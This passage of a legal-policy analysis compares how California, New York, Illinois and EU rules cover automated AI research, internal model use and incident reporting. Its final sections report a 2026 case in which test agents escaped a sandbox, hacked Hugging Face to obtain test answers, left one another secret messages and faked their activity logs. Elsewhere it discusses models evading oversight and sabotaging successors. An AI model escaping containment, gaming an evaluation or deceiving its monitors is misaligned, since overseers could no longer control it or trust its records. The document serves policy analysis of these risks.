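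The model in the example also does what its developer wants, so it isn't evading control. "Evading" describes something a model does, so it would be a stretch to use the word just because the developer could no longer keep up with the model's output.

Faster AI development alone doesn't meet SB 53's definition. Suppose a company would have taken two years to build a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but now takes one. In either case, SB 53 applies to the model once it exists. But public health agencies, other developers and the company's own safety staff have one year less to prepare, and the definition doesn't account for that. Developers' thresholds for AI research are meant to warn of this kind of loss.

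The harm levels also leave out other effects. If one company's lead gave it enormous political power, that alone wouldn't injure anyone or damage property. If its progress cut the value of its competitors by $100 billion, the loss wouldn't count because it would be in equity.

SB 53 also requires the damage to come from a single incident. Suppose faster research led to AI agents that carried out forty unrelated cyberattacks on their own, each causing $100 million in damage. The total would be $4 billion, but no one attack would come near $1 billion. The law doesn't define how far a single incident extends, so the state could argue that coordinated attacks by one system were a single incident. That argument would be much harder to make for unrelated attacks.

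### Can a successor's dangers count against the research model?

There is one textual argument for bringing automated research within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition refers to a developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", without specifying that they are the same model. If they can be different, a company's use of its research model could pose a catastrophic risk by contributing to an incident in which a successor model helps someone build a weapon.

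The act gives this reading some support. It provides that courts should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature found a need for laws that "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert people to serious risks.

A developer would have good replies. The act's thresholds are for assessing whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means the model being assessed. For a research model to lead to a catastrophe, it would have to help produce a dangerous successor, the successor's safeguards would have to fail, and someone would have to use the successor to cause harm on the required scale. The developer could say that a risk that depends on a model nobody has trained yet is neither foreseeable nor material.

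The argument is stronger the more the research model contributed to the successor, so it works best for full automation. If the model chose the training method, built the data and ran the training with little human help, one can reasonably say that its use materially contributed to what the successor later did. The argument is weak if the model only doubled the pace of work in a laboratory where people still made the decisions, for example by helping engineers write code faster, because they would probably have built the same successor anyway, only later.

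Even if the Attorney General won this argument, the benefit would be limited. A large developer already has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases a new frontier model, so the successor would get its own assessment. The broader reading would make the company consider the successor's dangers earlier, while it was still using the research model to build the successor. That could be valuable, but the company would still be assessing weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and evasion, and would not have to specify a pace of research that triggered further duties.

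An earlier version of SB 53 might have been easier to extend to AI research because it defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments folded that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk. A separate list of capabilities could have included those that lead to harm only indirectly, as the EU Code's list of systemic risk sources does. In the final act, a capability matters only if it could lead to one of the listed behaviours. Another change broadened the law by lowering the harm threshold from more than 100 deaths, as the committee described it, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

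The act's procedure for keeping up to date is unlikely to fill the gap. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are limited to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, and "catastrophic risk" is not among them. Legislators can still amend that definition, but no official is responsible for telling them when it has become outdated.

### New York and Illinois

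New York's governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, Pozza and colleagues report. The Act has the same harm levels, single-incident requirement and three behaviours as SB 53 so, like SB 53, it does not cover the model that doubles the pace of research.

Illinois reaches the same result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same three behaviours. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists four Senate amendments and none from the House.

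The three laws differ more in what officials can do next.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for not following one's framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
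| Officials' recommendations on changing the law | Only on which models and developers it covers | On any part | On any part |

New York's new office for frontier AI has the most room to act. It can make rules that add reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would "facilitate safety and transparency" in keeping with the act's purpose. For example, it could require large developers to report every quarter how much of their research is led by AI and how closely people check it.

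A company might object that the act is about catastrophic risk and that research speed isn't one. The office could answer that research speed affects how soon models capable of the listed harms will arrive, and so how much time the state has to prepare. This argument is more promising than stretching the definition, because the office would only need to show that the information served the act's purpose. A reporting rule still wouldn't be a threshold, since a company could continue its research whatever figure it reported.

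New York also requires slightly more of each framework. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds and the other required topics, whereas California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. A vague description would be harder to defend in New York. But the only thresholds a developer must describe are those for catastrophic risk, so the stricter wording doesn't require it to set one for AI research.

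### When a company writes the threshold itself

An AI research threshold can also gain legal force through a developer's own framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds, the safeguards that follow from its assessments, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. The Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

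The Attorney General might try to demand an AI research threshold under the requirement that a framework describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Not every leading developer has had such a threshold, so it's doubtful that there is a consensus. A developer could also meet the requirement to describe its approach by explaining why it decided against a threshold. If a national standards body recommended one, Californian developers would at least have to explain how they dealt with the recommendation. The equivalent argument under the EU Code is stronger because the Code requires the framework itself to be state of the art.

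A company that voluntarily includes a threshold in its framework can be penalized for not following it. The penalty clause applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for commitments that the law didn't require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it similarly said that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties.

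A company could argue in its defence that a passage on the speed of research isn't legally part of its framework, even if it appears in the same document, because the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. The company's reason for its threshold would then matter. If it had written that faster research might bring biological and cyber dangers before its safeguards were ready, the threshold would be a way of managing two of the listed risks, and the Attorney General would have a strong case. If it had written only that faster research could upset the balance of power between countries, the link to a listed behaviour would be much weaker.

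How much the duty achieves also depends on what the company promised. Consider two commitments that a framework might attach to the same threshold:

- "Once AI doubles our pace of research, we will not begin training a new model until an outside reviewer has examined our safety case."
- "Once AI doubles our pace of research, we will consider what further safeguards are appropriate."

The Attorney General could prove a breach of the reviewer commitment with little more than the date training began. The promise to consider safeguards is almost impossible to break, because a single meeting would satisfy it. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write vague commitments.

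Proving that the company had crossed the threshold would be even harder, because no court could confidently decide whether METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's acceleration should have been 2. A procedural failure would be easier to prove. The state could show that the company had promised an assessment every three months and skipped two, or that the staff responsible had found a doubling and executives had left their finding out of the record.

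Putting a threshold in the framework would also lead to more disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments under the framework, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. If the framework listed AI research as a risk, these summaries would have to cover it.

Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Figures on how much AI speeds up a company's research are valuable to competitors, so the public might learn that an assessment took place but little about what it found.

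### Who enforces the framework, and at what cost?

In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that attorneys general have the same exclusive role in New York and Illinois. A competitor or member of the public who thought a company had ignored its AI research threshold could therefore complain to the state but couldn't sue the company under these laws.

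California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. It is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million, and about a millionth of the valuation Anthropic sought in its share sale. The EU's maximum fine for breaching its duties is at least €15 million and rises with turnover.

The total could be higher if a court found many violations. Suppose a company promised to get outside approval before each major training run once it had crossed its threshold, and then started twenty runs without that approval. If that counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million in all three states. If it counts as twenty, the maximum is $20 million in California and $58 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. None of the acts explains how to count violations.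 New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners. This suggests that their legislators did not intend the penalties for breaking a framework to accrue daily.

The penalty clauses provide only for fines. They don't authorise a court to stop a training run or order a company to apply the safeguards it promised, although SB 53 does allow temporary court orders to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. All three acts leave other laws in place, so a state might have other remedies. Under these acts alone, a company in a close race with competitors could treat the fine as a minor expense. It would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules, particularly if it had to reassure investors or government customers.

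The state also has to learn about the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This criticism is particularly relevant to automated AI research. An outside tester might discover that a model gives dangerous answers about pathogens, but the evidence that research has sped up is in work logs, experiment records and internal forecasts that outsiders never see.

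SB 53 protects some employees who report a breach. It specifically covers staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, who can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, including by not following its framework. A research engineer who noticed that agents had taken over most of the team's work without the promised review might not be in this group. California's general whistleblower law would still apply, and SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations under that law. Illinois has similar provisions, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

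### Changing the threshold

Under all three acts, a developer can change its threshold at any time without approval or advance notice. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The same rules apply whether the change weakens or strengthens the framework.

A company that expected to cross its AI research threshold in June could remove the threshold in May and publish the new framework a few weeks later with a short explanation. The explanation would have to be honest, because the acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If internal messages showed that the company had dropped the threshold to avoid a delay, claiming scientific reasons might be a violation. But the threshold would usually be hard to measure, and a company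 could give that as its reason without misleading anyone.

It's also unclear which version of the framework applies during the 30 days. The state could argue that the published version binds the company until it is replaced, since the public has no other way of knowing what the company has promised. The company could point out that the acts explicitly allow it to make the change first and publish afterwards. If the company crossed the old threshold during the 30 days, the outcome of the case could depend on which version applies.

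Anthropic has argued, accurately, that SB 53 stops companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows, but the law still lets companies abandon them publicly. Anthropic's voluntary policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. If that policy had been its framework under SB 53, Anthropic could lawfully have made all of those changes, including removing the threshold for automating entry-level research, as long as it published its reasons on time.

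Frequent amendments aren't necessarily bad. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. If developers needed a regulator's permission for every amendment, they would make fewer improvements like this one, and they might be reluctant to write down an experimental threshold at all. A law could avoid much of that problem by requiring advance notice only for changes that weaken a commitment, for example by keeping the old version in force for 90 days after the company announces the change, but none of the three laws does this.

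### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". It has tiers for assessing what models can do in these areas, and it describes Anthropic's safeguards, how the company protects model weights and how it responds to safety incidents.

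Anthropic does not list automated AI research among the risks in its announcement of the compliance framework. Its threshold for AI research is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the announcement describes as a voluntary policy reflecting what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Version 3.4 of the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says that Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

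Anthropic was applying a voluntary policy when it determined in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold. If it had then dropped the security work and monitoring that the policy calls for, the Attorney General would have had no obvious breach to cite, unless the compliance framework contained the same promises. Some promises may well appear in both documents, because protecting model weights is useful against many dangers.

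The compliance framework's coverage of sabotage is relevant to one risk of automated AI research, that research agents will plant flaws in their successors. A serious assessment of sabotage would therefore have to consider how much research the company's models do and how well people check it. But a model could double the pace of research without sabotaging anything, and even a good assessment of sabotage would give the company no reason to slow down or add safeguards because of speed alone.

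It is unclear whether California could treat the voluntary policy as a legal framework anyway. The policy's wording is close to the act's. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", and the act defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements. But the act requires a developer to have one framework, Anthropic has named a different document as that framework, and in the policy it expressly rejects the statutory meaning of the key term.

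A court would probably accept Anthropic's division. Otherwise any safety policy a company published could expose it to fines, and companies would publish less.

The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework, because it also covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk outside compliance documents, such as in a voluntary report, a system card or an interview. A company whose internal analysis found that its research agents were likely to evade control and cause mass casualties couldn't publish the opposite, even in a voluntary report. The ban would be harder to apply to a false statement about the pace of research, because the state would have to show that the statement was about a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. Statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith are also exempt. An honest but poor estimate of acceleration would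 therefore not be a violation.

There is a good case for keeping two documents. A compliance framework has to satisfy several laws, and the company needs to be confident that it can keep every promise in it. A voluntary policy can include ambitious plans and untested thresholds. If Anthropic had to put everything in one document and could be fined for breaking it, it would probably remove the more ambitious parts. The drawback is that the law then applies to the dangers that are easiest to define, while the AI research threshold remains optional, even though Anthropic believes that automated AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers.

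Anthropic's proposal for a federal law wouldn't necessarily change this. According to the company's December 2025 summary, developers would have to publish how they assess and reduce serious risks, "including" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from misaligned model autonomy. The word "including" means the requirement could also cover AI research, but the proposal doesn't mention it.

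The same choice determines the legal position of other developers. OpenAI's and Google's voluntary frameworks include thresholds for AI research. If either company puts those thresholds into the framework it follows under SB 53, California can at least arguably enforce them. If it writes a separate compliance document limited to the statutory risks, as Anthropic appears to have done, the thresholds stay voluntary. Meta and xAI had no threshold for AI research in their 2025 frameworks, and the state laws gave them no reason to add one. The duty to follow one's own framework therefore puts more pressure on companies that make more commitments.

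### What Illinois's auditors could test

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this duty as unique to Illinois. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. Auditors must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

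The audit tests compliance with the act's section on frameworks. This includes the company's duty to follow its own framework, so an auditor could examine any AI research threshold in that framework. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

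Suppose a framework commits the company to checking every quarter whether AI has doubled the pace of its research, and to consulting an outside reviewer if it has. An auditor could check:

- whether the company made all four assessments that year, and who signed them;
- whether it used the baseline and the data that its framework specifies;
- whether anyone changed the method shortly before the result came in;
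- whether executives overruled the staff who did the assessment, and what reasons they gave;
- whether the outside reviewer got involved when the framework required it.

These checks would address much of the difficulty of enforcing the threshold in California. An auditor could review several years of records without waiting for a leak or having to prove that the true acceleration was 2 rather than 1.97. A finding that the company had ignored its own method would also give the Illinois Attorney General a starting point for enforcement.

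Auditors assess whether a company does what the act and its own framework require, so they couldn't object that its AI research threshold was too high or that it should have had one. Where they find material deviations, they must recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, not to the promises in its framework. A company with no AI research threshold could hand all of its research to AI and still receive a clean report if it followed its framework for the listed risks.

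A threshold in a separate voluntary policy would also fall mostly outside the audit. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the company publishes under the act. But if a company publishes its findings on AI research only under its voluntary policy, it could argue that they are irrelevant to the audit. An Illinois auditor might therefore see less on this subject than METR, a nonprofit that saw Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report in 2026 at the company's invitation. The auditor's best counterargument would be that the audited section also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that the auditor needs the underlying data to check the company's public claims.

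The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask to see the report itself, the company can still redact it on grounds such as trade secrets. It might argue that how much AI speeds up its research is a trade secret, which would let it withhold a figure the auditor knows from the officials who enforce the law.

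MultiState notes that the 2028 start date gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise these audits will need. They will also have to work out what counts as substantial compliance with a promise such as "we will consider what further safeguards are appropriate". Under the act, auditors are to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those were not designed to judge whether a company has properly measured the speed of its own research.

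## Do the rules cover models used only inside the company?

A model can speed up AI research without being released outside the company that built it. The developer doesn't have to sell access to benefit, as it would with a chatbot, because its own staff can use the model to build the next one. In November 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Without that promise, such use would presumably have started almost at once.

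Rules that take effect at release can therefore come too late, and they don't apply at all to a model that is never released. Suppose a company uses a model internally for nine months before releasing it, and the model doubles the pace of research. By the release date, the company has made progress that would have taken eighteen months without the model, and it may already be training the successor.

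Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models developers use internally will mostly be more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena think this gap could widen as companies use AI to accelerate their own research, leaving governments with an increasingly outdated picture of which models exist.

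### Does the EU AI Act apply to a model that isn't on the market?

The EU's Code of Practice does not cover models used only inside the company, according to Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so the Code also excludes models trained and used exclusively for internal AI research. He calls this a crucial gap because he considers internally deployed models a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

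The word "exclusively" matters because a company's duties begin before the day of release, and Papadatos doesn't claim otherwise. In the opening recital of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories recognise that they should manage risks along a model's entire lifecycle, including development before it reaches the market. Under Measure 1.2, they run quick evaluations at trigger points along the way, which they can define by training compute or stage of development. They may not proceed with development, use or release while risks are unacceptable. The glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a company's own researchers count as users.

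A company that plans to release a model in the EU therefore can't ignore the Code while the model is still doing internal research. If the company finds in the second month that the risks are unacceptable, it has to fix the problem before continuing, even if the release is seven months away.

These passages are less helpful for a model that the company never intends to release. The recital refers to development before and after a model reaches the market, which implies that the model is eventually released. The main deadlines also depend on release. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and must report to the AI Office by the time they do so. The deadline for finalising the framework depends only partly on release. A company must finalise it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) of the Act, and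 at least two weeks before release.

Supporters of broader coverage can also cite Measure 1.1, which requires the framework to take account of the models that a signatory is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The phrase "and/or" suggests that a model could be in use without being on the market, and the Code's definition of "model" doesn't mention the market. However, the Code can't extend the Act. If the Act doesn't cover a model, the Commission has nothing to enforce, even against a signatory.

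Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. "Always" could be read as cancelling the exemption for these models. A company could reply that recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, and that the "relevant" duties are still only those for models on the market. Even if the exemption applies to models with systemic risk, a company whose research model designs its next commercial model would struggle to argue that this work isn't essential to its products.

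The Code clearly supports applying the rules to a model before its planned release. The argument for applying them to a model that a company permanently keeps in-house is reasonable but not clear-cut, and the Commission would be taking a risk by basing a fine on it.

### What a provider has to tell the AI Office

When the Act does cover a model, the Code requires the company to send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable. Three of the required items concern AI research:

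- Measure 7.1 asks how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".
- Measure 7.3 asks how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how future models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies.
- Measure 7.5 asks for information on whether developing, releasing or using the model has materially changed the systemic risk landscape.

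From these two measures, the AI Office should learn a good deal about automated research. In the nine-month example, the company would have to disclose that its staff had used the model to build other models, and outline what it planned to build next. But it wouldn't have to give any figures. Measure 7.3 requires only a "high-level description", and neither measure mentions how much of the research AI performs or how much faster the research has become. A company might try to satisfy Measure 7.1 with a sentence saying that its engineers use the model widely.

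Measure 7.5 is more promising. It covers any material change that is relevant to how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's examples include new scaling laws, more efficient model designs, and reasoning that humans find harder to read, all of which automated research might produce. The pace of research is not among the examples, but if research sped up so much that staff had half as long to test each model, that would surely be relevant.

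A company can send its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. But it must send an interim report without delay, with the Measure 7.5 information and its reasons for proceeding.

After release, a company has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed. A company could therefore give the same model more and more research to do without having to make a regular update. It would still have to update the report if the change in use materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable, but the company itself decides whether that has happened.

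These reports could also reveal something about models that are not on the market. Suppose a company keeps its best research model to itself and uses it to build a commercial model for release in the EU. In its report on the commercial model, the company has to describe how it developed the model and whether it will use other AI models to develop it further. From this, the AI Office could learn that the research model exists and roughly what it does. But the company only has to justify the risks of the commercial model. If officials asked to evaluate the research model, the company could raise the market-placement argument again.

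### California's rules on internal use

SB 53 avoids this dispute because its duties don't depend on placing a model on a market. The copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The public learns less about a model kept inside the company, though, because the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it until it "deploys" the model. The act defines this as making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

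A large developer's framework, however, must cover internal use. It has to describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

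The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the reference to oversight reflects growing concern about systems that evade their controls. This concern is relevant to research agents because they often have access to the code and tools their overseers rely on.

The act doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic's use of about 30,000 internal agents is extensive by any standard, but a month-long trial by a team of ten may not be, even if the model makes an important discovery during it. Because the framework deals only with catastrophic risk as the act defines it, the review doesn't have to cover the speed of research.

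If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk of using its own models internally, it must also send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must do this every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential way to submit these summaries. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier period, after the law took effect, when the office had listed contact details but had not yet released an official reporting system.

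In principle, this is the most useful part of SB 53 for monitoring automated research, because officials get regular information about a model even if the company never releases it. But the wording weakens it. A company has to summarise "any" assessment, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. It would probably be breaking its own framework, which must explain how it assesses internal use, but it could write a framework that promises very little. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to do the assessments badly or skip them. The flexible schedule could also be a problem, because if a company that had doubled its pace of research reported once a year, each report would cover two years of progress at the old pace.

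The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public can't obtain them under California's public records law. The act expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and certain whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries of internal use. The summaries also won't appear in the anonymised annual report that the office must produce from 2027, which covers only incidents. The act doesn't expressly forbid sharing them, but a cautious official would have good reason not to. A summary showing that AI had taken over most of a laboratory's research could therefore stay with a few people in an emergency services agency.

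Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because surprising developments in AI research may first appear in reports on internal use, and the federal government may be better placed to act on them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. A company will probably be more candid if its competitors can't read the report. That supports keeping the summaries from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping them from the legislators who would have to change the law.

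### Which incidents count?

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
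2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

An incident can be reportable under SB 53 even if the model isn't public, and the state's reporting mechanism must record whether the incident involved internal use. But only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best research model and used the model to speed up its own research, SB 53 would not require an incident report unless someone was hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that this limit was deliberate, because amendments narrowed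 some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

The deadline is also uncertain because, according to Mondaq, the act doesn't define "discover". Anthropic's monitoring software flags far more transcripts than its staff read. If a flagged transcript showed an agent deceiving the company, it's unclear whether Anthropic would have "discovered" the incident when the software flagged it or only when an employee read it.

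The EU Code has much stricter incident reporting rules than California, at least for the models it covers. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured. The company must also explain the root cause and which safeguards failed, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

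The differences between the two regimes depend on what the company has done with the model.

| Stage | EU Code | California, for a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Quick evaluations at trigger points, if a release is planned | Framework applies |
| Extensive internal use | Company must judge the risks acceptable | Company reviews its safeguards and sends confidential summaries |
| Release | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
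| Never released | Coverage disputed | Internal use duties continue, but no transparency report |

Arnold and Llerena report that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way as California, so all three states have the same gap. New York may be able to close it more easily, because its new office can add reporting requirements through rulemaking. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow rulemaking powers of this kind for incidents and for models that aren't public. They worry that in Illinois, information about internal use will sit in a state agency that can't share it. The state's auditors could still help from 2028 by checking whether a company carried out the assessments of internal use that its framework promises.

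### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how these rules apply to models under internal evaluation. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

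OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Some of this became public only in late August, in a report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

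#### California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In the state's view, OpenAI's public disclosure was therefore voluntary. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, which did not trigger the law either.

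Snow's answer is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is harder to understand for the fourth, deception, which Arnold and Llerena examined in July. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but might also have just used every available means to solve the task. They also thought the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. Their main doubt was whether an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm could demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied.

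The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead whoever reads them. Snow testified before METR's report came out. The breach also involved, on a small scale, two of the behaviours in the state's definition of catastrophic risk: an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. The Office of Emergency Services could still reasonably conclude that the risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage had not materially increased, but the argument for requiring a report is stronger than it was on 10 August. If the law did apply, OpenAI's 15 days to report would have ended on 5 August at the latest, since it clearly knew of its agents' involvement by 21 July.

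OpenAI also had duties that didn't depend on whether the breach was a reportable incident. As a large developer, it had to have a framework that covered catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they mentioned the risk of agents escaping a test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. That investigation could establish whether OpenAI followed its framework. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

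#### The EU and New York

OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would comply with the EU Code. If the five-day deadline applied and OpenAI learned on 21 July that its agents were involved, it had to report to the AI Office by 26 July, or earlier if it knew sooner. Whether the deadline applied depends on whether the breach was "serious" and the Act covered the models. OpenAI called only the more capable model "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI could not rely on the market-placement objection for that model.

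Reports under the Code go to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders wouldn't normally see one. The Commission couldn't yet have enforced the deadline, because its powers began on 2 August. The breach could also have required an update to the Model Report on Sol, even if the unreleased model had acted alone, because the Code lists an incident involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for an update. New York's act was not yet in force.

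#### What voluntary disclosure left out

Most of the public information about the breach comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI gave access to. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

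A report under SB 53 probably wouldn't have answered that question, because the act requires so little detail. One under the EU Code should have answered part of it, since the company must describe the chain of events and any failures of its safeguards.

In August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, though he is not a neutral judge of what his own bill would have achieved. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

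*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. The report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement. The breach shows that the first recommendation will take work, because state officials concluded that the law didn't entitle them to a report.

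Companies don't always volunteer the information either. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident.

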